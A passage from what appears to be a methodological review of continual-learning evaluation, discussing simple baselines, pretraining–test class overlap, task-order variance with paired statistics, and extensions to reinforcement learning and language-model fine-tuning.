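| ImageNet-A | 45.3 | 49.8 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| DomainNet | 45.2 | 63.7 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| ObjectNet | 51.2 | 55.1 | 47.7 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.3 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| CUB | 85.1 | 74.6 | 84.9 | unstable | 81.4 |
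| Cars | 35.6 | 36.5 | 29.7 | unstable | 46.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 94.4 |

OnlyPrompt beats class averages on seven of the nine datasets, including by 21 points on DomainNet. Comparing it with an output layer alone better measures what the prompts add, because OnlyPrompt uses the same kind of layer. By that comparison, the prompts add 2.7 to 10.1 points on seven datasets and nothing on OmniBenchmark or Caltech-256.

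First-task adaptation depends heavily on which classes come first. APER scored 17 points below plain class averages on ImageNet-A, and RanPAC's results on CUB and Cars varied too much between runs to report. This instability resembles RanPAC's collapses when Cha and Cho transferred its hyperparameters.

OnlyPrompt does worse than class averages on OmniBenchmark and CUB, where later tasks contain close relatives of earlier classes, such as a duck after a swan. Thede and colleagues found that the trained output layer was better within each task on these datasets but gave overconfident scores across tasks. Class averages avoid this bias, so OnlyPrompt's worse results come from its classifier, not necessarily its prompts.

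A stronger frozen baseline further narrows the case for training on every task. RanDumb's version for pretrained networks keeps its decorrelated class averages but replaces the random features with frozen pretrained ones. It scored well above OnlyPrompt on Cars (67.1%), CUB (88.5%) and OmniBenchmark (75.3%), and about the same on CIFAR-100 (86.8%). OnlyPrompt scored higher on ImageNet-R (72.1% against 64.9%) and ImageNet-A (55.0% against 42.2%). These figures come from two papers that may have used different pretrained weights, but the gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are large enough to make those results the best evidence that training on every task helps.

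Prabhu and colleagues also report that prompt methods collapse when each new task has only one class. They suspect that prompts trained on so few classes don't generalise. The cause may be simpler, because many of these methods ignore the outputs for other tasks during training. When a task has one class, only one output remains, so its probability is always 1 and the loss is always zero. The network then has nothing to learn from, so the collapse is weak evidence about prompts in tasks with several classes.

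Papers on newer prompt methods still report large gains. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) introduced MISA, which trains its prompts on ImageNet before the task sequence starts. In a single-pass setting with blurred task boundaries, MISA reached 80.6%, compared with 67.1% for DualPrompt, and took almost the same time per batch. But on ImageNet-R, no prompt type in its ablation finished above 43.9%. Class averages reached 53% to 56% on ImageNet-R in the three studies above, and blurred boundaries don't affect them. The pretrained weights may again differ, but the comparison suggests that a method can outperform every other prompt method and still be less accurate than class averages, which require no training.

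### Classes shared between pretraining and test data

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 classes, which include many of the same animals and objects as CIFAR-100. Such a network has already learned to tell a trout from a shark by training on both together. When the two later appear in different tasks, the hardest part of class-incremental learning is already done, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a method can learn new classes in sequence. Zhou and colleagues call it meaningless to evaluate methods that use these networks on ImageNet itself.

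Removing the shared classes from pretraining is the obvious remedy. Kim and colleagues removed 389 of the 1,000 classes in the smaller ImageNet-1k because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. They then pretrained a network on the other 611. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) compares this network with training from scratch, averaged over five experiments:

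| Method | From scratch | Pretrained without shared classes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 46.88 | 66.89 | 20.0 |
| PASS | 32.42 | 68.25 | 35.8 |

Pretraining still helps a lot, so shared classes can't be the only reason for high scores. It also changes the ranking. DER++ leads by 14 points when trained from scratch but trails by one point after pretraining.

In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, three methods that start from a network pretrained on the 611 classes reached 62% to 65% on CIFAR-100, while methods using the standard network usually reach 80% or more. But the standard network is larger and was trained on far more images, so the shared classes can explain only part of the gap, and this comparison doesn't measure how much.

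For comparing methods, the overlap's effect on the margin between them matters more than its effect on their scores. MISA's developers repeated their experiments with the cleaned network and added a set of medical images. MISA beat MVP, an earlier prompt method, on all eight reported measures, by 6 to 21 points. The overlap therefore didn't create MISA's lead, even if it had raised both methods' scores.

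Weaker pretraining can change the margin between methods, though. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (Tang, Peng and Zheng, 2023) reports that L2P and DualPrompt did well on CIFAR-100 with a strongly pretrained network, but clearly worse with one pretrained on Tiny ImageNet. When the network had trained only on the first task, the paper's own method, which learns to generate its prompts, did far better than both.

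Some papers use ImageNet-R to argue that overlap doesn't explain their results. *Singular Value Fine-tuning for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), for example, cites its average accuracy of 70.1% there. The drawings and paintings in ImageNet-R have a new style, so a good result makes it unlikely that the network merely recognises familiar photographs. But the images show ImageNet's own classes, so the overlap in classes remains.

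A direct measurement would need two networks of the same size, one pretrained without the classes that resemble the test data and the other without an equal number of unrelated classes with as many images in total. Running the new method and class averages on both networks would separate the effect of the similar classes on scores from their effect on the margin between the two methods.

A classifier based on class averages is a useful partial control when nobody can inspect the pretraining data, because it benefits from any overlap with the test data, as the method being tested does. *PECTP* (2024) uses one such classifier, SimpleCIL, to separate its own gain from what the pretrained network provides. For networks that match images with text, the equivalent control is the pretrained network without further training. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports that this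 control beat the best continual-learning methods of the time, but warns that CLIP may have seen some of the test classes during pretraining.

### A minimal set for each claim

The baselines should use the same weights, image preparation and data augmentation as the new method, and the same care in tuning.

| Claim | Baselines to include |
|---|---|
| A replay method trained from scratch uses its memory well | GDumb with the same memory, and plain replay with the same number of updates |
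| An online method without stored images learns good features | RanDumb, and the decorrelated classifier on the method's own features |
| Prompts or adapters improve a pretrained network | Plain and decorrelated class averages, an output layer that ignores other tasks during training, and one prompt shared by all images |
| Adapting on the first task is enough | Class averages without adaptation, and the same added weights trained on every task, over several class orders |
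| A particular mechanism, such as prompt selection, causes the gain | The same method without the mechanism, with a similar number of trained weights |
| The method learns classes the pretrained network didn't know | Class averages on a network pretrained without those classes |

The third row takes the least compute to check, since class averages need only one pass through the frozen network. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) includes a slightly more elaborate version. It compresses frozen ResNet-18 features from 512 numbers to 16 and gives them to TabPFN, a pretrained classifier for tabular data, which refits to the stored examples at every test without gradient training. This compression may discard useful information, so a team using this baseline should also try keeping more than 16 numbers per example.

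## Changing the task order, the task composition and the trained layers

A method can beat every simple baseline on one sequence of tasks and lose to some of them on another. Shuffling the class list changes which classes share a task and the order of the tasks, so each shuffle gives a slightly different benchmark. Six classes, for example, can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, and the pairs can be ordered in six ways, which makes 90 sequences. For 100 classes split into ten tasks of ten, there are about 10⁹² sequences.

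### All 90 orders of a small benchmark

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used a benchmark small enough to test completely. They took six CIFAR-100 classes, made three tasks of two classes each, and ran every method on all 90 sequences. They then looked at the three sequences produced by the seeds 0, 42 and 1993, which many papers use. These are the final accuracies:

| Method | Lowest of 90 | Highest of 90 | Range over the three usual seeds |
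|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5 | 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 |
| DER | 16.8 | 45.5 | 24.2 to 34.2 |
| iCaRL | 36.3 | 53.3 | 43.0 to 43.0 |
| L2P | 71.8 | 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5 | 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |

iCaRL scored 43.0% on all three of the usual sequences. A paper would have reported a standard deviation of zero for a method whose accuracy varies by 17 points. The three seeds also put EWC's worst case two points above DER's, when it is really four points below. RanPAC hardly varies at all, since its whole range amounts to two of the 600 test images.

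Such a small benchmark exaggerates the effect, because swapping two classes changes two of the three tasks. With 100 classes in random groups, much of the variation averages out, and Cha and Cho often found a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. The effect also depends on the method and the data. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tested 50 random sequences in each of several domains and found ranges from 2% to 22%.

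Estimating a method's mean accuracy takes far fewer random orders than Lai and colleagues claim. They argue that random orders are impractical even for this purpose, because by their theorem it takes about 20,000 orders to get within ten points of the true mean for 100 classes. Their figure grows with the number of possible sequences, but the precision of a random sample depends on its size and on the spread of the results. For the same reason, an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. To get within ten points 95% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the spread, gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 185 orders, for any number of classes. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, nine orders are enough to get within one point 95% of the time.

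A few random orders are much worse for finding the extremes. Lai and colleagues therefore use CLIP to measure how similar the class names are, and build one hard and one easy order from the result. The hard order puts similar classes in the same task, and the easy one spreads them across tasks. This usually got closer to the true extremes than the three random orders did, though not for DER, where the lowest accuracy found this way was 26.4%. The method is a useful stress test for the worst case, but its results should not be included in the mean, because deliberately extreme orders are not a random sample.

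### Comparing two methods on the same orders

Some orders are hard for nearly every method. If two methods run on the same orders, a researcher can subtract one accuracy from the other within each order, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Here are invented final accuracies for methods A and B:

| Order | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| 2 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 3 | 61 | 57 | 4 |
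| 4 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| Mean | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

If one paper had tested A on order 2 and another had tested B on order 4, B would have seemed to lead by 11 points. If both had used the same order, A would have led by zero to four points, depending on the order.

The standard error measures how much the mean difference would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new orders. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples gives

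√(4.5²/5 + 4.9²/5) ≈ 3.0 points,

so a lead of two points means nothing. The paired calculation uses only the last column:

1.6/√5 ≈ 0.7 points.

The lead is now 2.8 standard errors. With five orders, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the lead, so it runs from just above zero to just under four points. Without pairing, each method would need about 90 orders to reach the same precision.

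The gain comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two methods' accuracies rise and fall together:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In the example, this is 20.5 + 24.5 − 2 × 21.25 = 2.5. Pairing helps much less if different orders are difficult for different methods. It also requires the accuracy for every order, which papers should publish because a table of means and standard deviations doesn't contain it.

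The random seed adds variation in results even when the class order is fixed. To measure how much variation comes from each source, a team can run many seeds on one order and then many orders with one seed. For comparing two methods, it is more efficient to change both the order and the seed in every run.

Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of one point across task orders and 1.5 points across seeds. Running five orders with one seed each gives a standard error of √((1² + 1.5²)/5), or about 0.8 points. Running five seeds on a single order gives √(1² + 1.5²/5), or about 1.2 points. A researcher using the second design would report only about 0.7 points, because the results show only the variation between seeds.

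### Measuring agreement between whole rankings

With more than two methods, Kendall's tau summarises how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. If one protocol ranks five methods A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, then A and B swap, as do D and E. The other eight of the ten pairs keep their order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

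A tau of 0.6 is weaker agreement than it may seem. Of the 120 possible rankings of five methods, 14 differ from a given ranking in the order of at most two pairs, so two unrelated rankings would reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Tau also gives every swap the same weight, whether the two methods are 0.1 or ten points apart and whether they are at the top or the bottom of the ranking, so it should always appear next to the accuracies.

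### Training more or fewer layers

Most comparisons also fix the number of trained layers without discussing it. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (August 2026), Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu varied it for five methods: LwF, SI, an online version of EWC, GEM (which uses stored examples to restrict weight updates) and DER. They trained the last one, two, three or six blocks of a ResNet-18, or all eight, and froze the rest. They used CIFAR-100 and four datasets of small greyscale images, with the same 11 task orders for every method and number of trained blocks.

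For each order, they ranked the methods at every depth and computed tau between the depths. The average ran from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters. Each swap among ten pairs lowers tau by 0.2, so these averages correspond to about two and a half swapped pairs and one. The shallowest and deepest settings disagreed most. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100:

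| Blocks trained | EWC | SI | GEM | LwF | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 52 | 57 | 52 | 62 | 63 |
| Last three | 62 | 62 | 57 | 75 | 75 |
| Last six | 64 | 62 | 61 | 79 | 79 |
| All eight | 65 | 63 | 71 | 80 | 80 |

GEM and EWC are level in last place when only one block is trained, but GEM leads EWC by six points and SI by eight when all blocks are trained. GEM's accuracy varied by only about a point between task orders, which is too little to explain this change. LwF and DER are the top two methods at every depth and are never more than about a point apart.

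Fashion-MNIST has the lowest tau but gives weaker evidence that depth changes the ranking. GEM and DER have the two highest means at every depth on this dataset. The other three methods often differ by only a few points, while their accuracies vary by two to eight points between task orders, so some of the swaps in rank are probably due to chance. A simple control would be to train the same methods twice at the same depth, with different seeds, and compute tau between the repeats. If this tau were also near 0.5, depth would not be responsible for the disagreement.

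The researchers also link depth to forgetting. For LwF on Fashion-MNIST, gradients grew as more blocks were trained, and forgetting rose from 10 to 21 points. Larger gradients correlated with more forgetting, especially at greater depth. Most other methods showed a similar overall trend.

This doesn't establish that large updates cause the forgetting. A gradient's length depends on all the trained weights, so it tends to increase when more of them are trained. The experiments also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. On CIFAR-100, LwF's forgetting stayed between 5 and 8 points at every depth, while GEM's rose from 15 to 26 and then fell to 16. Training more layers still raised LwF's accuracy there by 18 points.

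Several limits make it hard to apply the results elsewhere. The images are small, and the model receives the task number at test time. The researchers used the same learning rate and penalty strengths at every depth, and they acknowledge that this may account for some of the swaps. The network also started from random weights, so its frozen blocks were never trained. People normally freeze pretrained layers, and the ranking may depend on depth quite differently in that case.

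The comparison also omits sequential fine-tuning, so it can't show whether a method that moved up the ranking also improved relative to that baseline. It is unclear which method "DER" refers to, because the paper cites Dynamically Expandable Representation, but one graph's caption describes a method that replays stored outputs, as Dark Experience Replay does.

### Mixing classes from five datasets

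Li and colleagues changed the make-up of the tasks much more drastically. They used five datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, which contains letters in many fonts. Usually each dataset is one task. In their "category-randomized" arrangement, they pooled all the classes, shuffled them and divided them into new tasks, so one task might contain a handwritten 7, a dog and an aeroplane. A home robot might similarly have to learn a new plant and a new pair of shoes on the same day.

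The next table gives final accuracies, with standard deviations, for ten of the 20 methods:

| Method | One dataset per task | Mixed tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.10 ± 0.07 | 58.02 ± 4.16 | −29.08 |
| InfLoRA | 83.67 ± 0.93 | 57.13 ± 9.25 | −26.54 |
| DualPrompt | 73.53 ± 1.52 | 52.81 ± 2.03 | −20.72 |
| WA | 83.56 ± 0.40 | 71.51 ± 4.22 | −12.05 |
| BiC | 51.64 ± 0.75 | 47.54 ± 10.34 | −4.10 |
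| iCaRL | 81.18 ± 0.88 | 81.79 ± 1.66 | +0.61 |
| EWC | 26.24 ± 4.93 | 28.70 ± 5.88 | +2.46 |
| SD-LoRA | 69.03 ± 1.33 | 73.39 ± 9.60 | +4.36 |
| LwF | 39.79 ± 4.55 | 54.86 ± 5.45 | +15.07 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.94 ± 3.14 | 76.78 ± 6.17 | +23.84 |

In their discussion, Li and colleagues give EWC's gain as 3.9 points, but the accuracies in their table differ by 2.46.

Fifteen of the 20 methods lost accuracy and five gained. RanPAC fell from second place to eleventh, while iCaRL rose from eighth to second with almost no change in its score, so which of them ranks higher depends on which of the two arrangements is used.

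Li and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged. Even with only three, the changes for RanPAC, InfLoRA and MoE-Adapter4CL would be about five standard errors or more, so chance can't explain them. The changes for BiC, EWC and SD-LoRA would be less than one standard error, so they should count as no change. If each seed also reshuffles the classes, the larger standard deviations in the mixed arrangement may come from differences in the tasks between runs rather than from unstable training.

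Average accuracy is a poor way to compare the two arrangements, because they have different classes at every stage except the last. ER-AML's average accuracy rose by 6.7 points, although its final accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

### Why RanPAC should not have fallen

Li and colleagues conclude that many methods exploit similarities among the classes within a task. When the classes have nothing in common, a prompt for the whole task has to be a compromise. They say RanPAC's performance falls for a similar reason, because its fixed random projection has difficulty separating such different classes within one task.

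RanPAC's own equations contradict this. Write h for an image's features after the random projection. RanPAC's square matrix G is the sum of hhᵀ over all training images, and its vector c for class y is the sum of h over that class's images. The score of class y for a test image is

hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small stabilising constant, as in RanDumb. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms or on how someone groups them. As *RanPAC* points out, G and the class vectors come out the same for any sequence of the same images. By the end, the classifier has to separate the same classes in both arrangements, with the same projection.

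That leaves two parts of RanPAC that can depend on the tasks, the adaptation of the pretrained network on the first task and the choice of λ by cross-validation during the sequence. In the original experiments on seven datasets, leaving out the adaptation lowered accuracy by between zero and 11.5 points, so losing its whole benefit would not explain a fall of 29 points. The adaptation would have to do harm, which would be surprising because a first task with classes from several datasets should represent the later tasks better than a single dataset does. A badly chosen λ is plausible, given RanPAC's unstable runs elsewhere, but if it had caused occasional collapses, the standard deviation would have been far above four points.

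The metric may explain some of the fall. Li and colleagues average accuracy across tasks, so each of the five datasets counts for a fifth when there is one dataset per task. When tasks mix datasets, those with more test images count for more. SVHN's standard test set has 26,032 images, compared with 10,000 each for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so SVHN could count for around 40% unless the library balances the test sets. The average for a method that scores 55% on SVHN and 95% on each of the others would then drop from 87% to 79%, even with the same predictions.

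The cause of the difference can be narrowed down by running RanPAC on both arrangements with the first-task adaptation switched off and λ and the random projection fixed. Each test image should then get the same prediction in both runs, apart from rounding. If the predictions match but the scores differ, the metric is the cause. If the predictions differ, there is probably a mistake in the code or the data handling. If both match, the original difference came from the adaptation or λ.

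### Other explanations for the mixed results

Li and colleagues' explanation could still be right for the prompt methods, but there is a strong alternative. When each task is a separate dataset, an image's style identifies its task. A photograph of a house number can only belong to SVHN, so the model mainly has to choose among ten digits. Mixing the classes removes this cue, much as shuffling the test batches did for DAP, and may also put two similar digits from the same dataset in different tasks.

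Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, provide some evidence for this. They used a style-transfer network to give each CIFAR-100 task its own visual style. Forgetting fell for five of the six methods they tested, including from 59 to 26 points for iCaRL and from 49 to 23 for LwF. The features of different tasks also formed more clearly separated clusters. Forgetting may have fallen partly because the restyled images are harder to recognise, so the models learned less initially, but Chen and Zhou also report much less forgetting on the first task alone.

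L2P was the exception, as its forgetting rose from 4 points to 13 and its accuracy dropped from 91% to 61%. Distinct styles therefore hurt L2P in this experiment, whereas in Li and colleagues' test it lost 17 points when the datasets no longer had their own tasks. Neither the distinct styles nor the loss of separate tasks explains both results.

In Lai and colleagues' six-class experiments, most methods did better when similar classes were in different tasks, which is also evidence against the idea that related classes make a task easier. The comparison is indirect, because the classes all came from one dataset and their similarity was based on their names, but it does show that putting related classes together doesn't reliably help.

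The methods that improved need separate explanations. For LwF, a plausible one is that the new images in mixed tasks look more like the old ones. LwF stores no old images, so it can match the earlier network's outputs only on the new task's images. If that network has seen only handwritten digits, its outputs for photographs of dogs contain little information about digits. Outputs for more similar images contain more, so matching them preserves more of what the network learned.

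Li and colleagues suggest that MoE-Adapter4CL's separate modules, called experts, can each specialise in one kind of class within a mixed task. But the method also identifies the task from the distribution of the images, which should be easiest when every task is a different dataset. So the result to explain may be the 52.94% rather than the 76.78%, especially since RAPF, which also builds on CLIP, reached 87.88% in the same arrangement.

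A better experiment would vary relatedness and style separately. CIFAR-100 suits this, because its classes already form 20 groups of five, such as fish or household furniture. The design has four versions:

| | One style per task | All styles in every task |
|---|---|---|
| Related classes together | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Related classes spread out | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Accuracy should fall from the top row to the bottom one if methods exploit related classes, and from left to right if they exploit differences in style. Joint training on each version would show whether the images themselves had become harder to classify. The researchers should also record each method's accuracy when it is given the task number. If that accuracy stays high while ordinary accuracy falls, the method can still tell classes apart within a task and only has trouble identifying which task an image belongs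 to.

### How many orders to run

The number of task orders needed depends on the margin and on how much the difference between the two methods varies from order to order. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real margin, using a paired test at the usual 5% level and a new seed for each order.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 4 points |
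|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 points | 34 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 points | 128 | 34 | 10 |

The usual three task orders are enough only when the margin between methods is several times the standard deviation across orders. In the invented comparison of A and B, the margin was 2 points and the standard deviation was 1.6, which calls for seven or eight orders. Getting a clear result from five was therefore slightly lucky.

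In practice, a team can proceed like this:

1. Run both methods on the same five random orders, with a new seed for each order.
2. Compute the difference for each order and its standard deviation.
3. Choose the smallest margin that would matter, and read the number of orders from the table. Round up generously, because the true standard deviation can be nearly three times the one estimated from five orders.
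4. Run the remaining orders before looking at the result again. Stopping as soon as the lead looks significant produces too many false leads.
5. Report every difference, including the orders on which the new method lost.

If running that many orders is impractical, the paper can still report the margin with its confidence interval and leave the two methods unranked. Comparing five methods involves ten pairs, so one of them is quite likely to look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by ten corrects for this but requires more orders.

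Testing more random task orders shows only how results vary with order. Readers who expect unrelated classes to arrive together also need results on tasks that mix such classes. Those who can train only the last few layers need a comparison in which every method trains only those layers, with its hyperparameters retuned for that setting.

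## Applying the checks to reinforcement learning, language models and agents

The checks so far come mostly from image classification, where a fixed set of test images has known answers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and learns from rewards, so its training data depend on how it behaved earlier. A language model often answers in free text instead of picking one of a hundred classes. People also build agents from language models, giving them tools and letting them work through a task, and they often improve these agents by rewriting the instructions or code around the model while its weights stay the same. The checks still apply, but each one needs some translation:

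| Check | Reinforcement learning | Language models | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hints | Withhold the task number, and see whether training uses the task boundaries | See whether the prompt lists the possible answers | See whether the optimiser used examples of the test tasks |
| Tune fairly | Tune on a small part of the agent's lifetime | Retune the learning rate of plain fine-tuning | Search on some tasks and test on others |
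| Equalise resources | Count steps in the environment and weight updates | Count training tokens and stored text | Count attempts at tasks and model calls |
| Add simple baselines | Replay with a recurrent network | Sequential fine-tuning and plain replay | The original agent, and the last version that worked |
| Measure the spread | Many seeds | Several task orders and seeds | Repeat the optimisation as well as the test |

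### Tuning on part of a lifetime

Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually try each hyperparameter configuration for 200 million frames, pick the best one and report its results over 200 million frames. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this lifetime tuning and argue that it makes no sense for an agent that is meant to keep learning after deployment. They restrict the search instead:

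1. Run every configuration for the first k per cent of the lifetime, with several seeds.
2. Choose a configuration by its total reward, its reward near the end of this trial, or the result of its worst seed.
3. Start new agents with that configuration and run them for the whole lifetime.

The experiments tested DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which handles continuous actions such as the movements of a robot's joints. All the algorithms did about equally well with lifetime tuning, but recent algorithms for continual reinforcement learning beat the standard ones when tuning was restricted. Fair tuning therefore produced a performance gap here, although it had narrowed several in image classification.

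*Position* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tuned DQN on 1% of its lifetime in two small games and on 20% (300,000 of 1.5 million steps) in Jelly Bean World, a larger simulated environment. It tuned SAC on 1% of its lifetime on a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk and later has to run. Agents tuned on only part of their lifetime often learned faster at first than agents tuned on all of it, but then got much worse.

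A short search favours fast learning and can't detect damage that appears later. In Catch, one of the small games, it gave DQN a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate from lifetime tuning. Tuning EWC's penalty strength on the first task has the same weakness, although first-task tuning worked well for replay methods in image classification.

The preprint tested several additions that might prevent the decline. One pulls the weights towards their initial values, and another, CReLU, keeps half of the network's units active. PT-DQN splits DQN into a permanent and a temporary network, and layer normalisation rescales the network's activations.

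| Addition | Catch | Cart-pole | Jelly Bean World | Walking, then running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards initial weights | Good | Slows the decline | Best | Worse than plain SAC |
| CReLU | Good | Good under one of three selection rules | Good, then collapses | Best single addition |
| PT-DQN | Good | Fairly steady under two of three rules | Helps | – |
| Layer normalisation | Fails under two of three rules | Consistently good | Partly worse than plain DQN | – |

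Most of the additions helped in most environments, but none of those in the table helped in all of them. Layer normalisation is a general training technique from 2016, so its success in Cart-pole is not evidence for methods designed specifically for continual learning.

The comparison also needs the default configuration as a control. For DQN in Catch, the preprint lists the same values for the defaults and for lifetime tuning, so someone who kept the defaults would apparently have avoided the bad learning rate. For SAC, the search didn't include the defaults, because the largest replay memory it covered held 10,000 steps and the default holds a million. Some of the standard algorithms' losses may therefore come from the search, and a careful engineer could avoid them. However, default values usually come from someone else's long experiments, and a truly new environment may have none.

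### Replay with a recurrent network

Simple baselines can do surprisingly well in reinforcement learning too. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Caccia, Mueller and colleagues built 3RL by combining SAC with plain replay and a recurrent network, which summarises the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards. The agent receives no task number, so it has to infer from experience whether to push a door or pull it, for example.

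In tests with eight seeds, 3RL beat all the other continual methods on two sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks, one with ten tasks and one with 20. The methods it beat included ones that received the task number and had separate outputs for each task. On the 20-task sequence, 3RL also matched a version that trained on all the tasks together.

3RL's recurrent network didn't improve learning on single tasks, and larger networks made every method worse, so neither better single-task learning nor network size explains the result. Caccia and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network relates new tasks to earlier ones. They found that 3RL's updates for different tasks conflicted less, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

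However, the continual methods learned only four of the ten tasks in the shorter sequence, and training a separate model for each task still gave the highest success rate on the current task. 3RL also keeps a separate replay memory for each task, so its training program needs a signal when the task changes. Its policy doesn't use the task number, but a robot without that signal couldn't run the published procedure unchanged.

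Starting from a large pretrained model may make even replay unnecessary. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on one task after another with reinforcement learning. Plain sequential fine-tuning lost less than 2% on earlier tasks, and replay did not improve performance. In this setting, fine-tuning is a serious competitor, and researchers who include it only as a routine baseline may overlook their best method.

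### What a fine-tuned language model forgets

Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, asked whether sequential fine-tuning is as harmful to language models as assumed. They split one of their benchmarks, CLINC150, which contains 150 kinds of user request, into 15 tasks. As they trained a model on one task after another, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, much as an image classifier's would.

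They then froze the network and trained a new output layer on the data from all 15 tasks, a procedure called linear probing. With Pythia-410m, which has 410 million weights, this reached 91.1%. The network still contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, so the forgetting was in the old output layer.

Probing uses data that a continual learner doesn't have, so 91.1% is not an achievable score for one. It also doesn't measure what the model learned during the sequence, because the probe had already reached 91.1% on CLINC150 before the sequence started. The results on FewRel, where the model names the relation between two things in a sentence, are more informative. Probe accuracy rose from 52.2% to 77.4% with plain fine-tuning and to 81.5% with a version of LAMOL, which replays examples that the model generates. The network therefore learned something extra with LAMOL, even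 though its ordinary accuracy was only 28.4%.

Zheng and colleagues built a stronger baseline, SEQ*, from these findings:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the first task for one to three passes, then freeze it.
2. For each later task, train only the output weights of the new classes.
3. If no old examples are available and the model gets no task number, score each class by the angle between its weights and the text's features.
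4. Optionally, create the outputs for all future classes at the start.

Step 4 requires the number of tasks in advance, so it uses information about the future. The next table shows final accuracy with Pythia-410m, without a task number or stored examples. The second column shows the best result from six published methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published method | Plain fine-tuning | SEQ* | SEQ* with the number of tasks |
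|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic3Datasets | 74.5 | 19.7 | 50.8 | 70.6 |
| CLINC150 | 47.1 | 9.3 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Banking77 | 57.0 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 67.1 |
| FewRel | 37.1 | 13.4 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| TACRED | 32.7 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 44.3 |

Without the hint about sequence length, SEQ* wins on three of the five datasets. With it, SEQ* also wins on Banking77, so the ranking there depends on knowing the sequence length in advance. SEQ* was also faster on CLINC150, taking 24 minutes, while five published methods took between 68 and 199 minutes.

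Most of the gain comes from the output layer. Replacing SEQ*'s angle-based output layer with an ordinary one lowers its accuracy on CLINC150 from 76.0% to 19.1%. When fine-tuning used the angle-based layer, freezing the old output weights raised accuracy from 6.0% to 64.3%, even though the rest of the network kept training. The same change barely helped on CIFAR-100, where the network had started from random weights and had much less prior learning to rely on.

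A frozen network does worse when it has to learn something new. On Few-NERD, which uses detailed labels such as "airport" and "hotel", SEQ* scored 28.1%, while the published method CPFD scored 34.7%. On Topic3Datasets, similar topics appear in different tasks, and a frozen output layer can't adjust the boundary between them. The models were small, with at most 1.2 billion weights, and all the tasks were classification.

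### Later comparisons of language models

When a model writes its answers, the instruction often reveals the task. The question "Is this review positive or negative?" has only two sensible answers, so the model has much the same information as an image classifier that is given the task number. Forgetting can also affect abilities outside the test sequence. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, treats preserving the model's ability to follow instructions as the practical goal of an eight-task sequence.

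Many recent methods build on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In a 15-task comparison, *GeRe* (2025) found that plain LoRA, which trained 0.042% of the weights, forgot less than fine-tuning the whole model. *GeRe*'s own method, which replays general text, also outperformed O-LoRA, a method designed to keep the matrices added for different tasks from interfering with one another. The O-LoRA paper had claimed to beat replay, but its comparison used replay of examples from earlier tasks, so the two claims don't strictly conflict. O-LoRA also lost general abilities in the *GeRe* comparison, which task scores alone would not have shown.

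Plain fine-tuning isn't always the best method. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) tested seven methods on the same language model, using two benchmarks with two task orders each. Methods that use adapters to separate the tasks beat sequential LoRA, but no method was best in every case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and also found none that handled every kind of change. For example, prompt-based methods learned quickly but overwrote earlier abilities, while distillation preserved old knowledge but made it harder to update.

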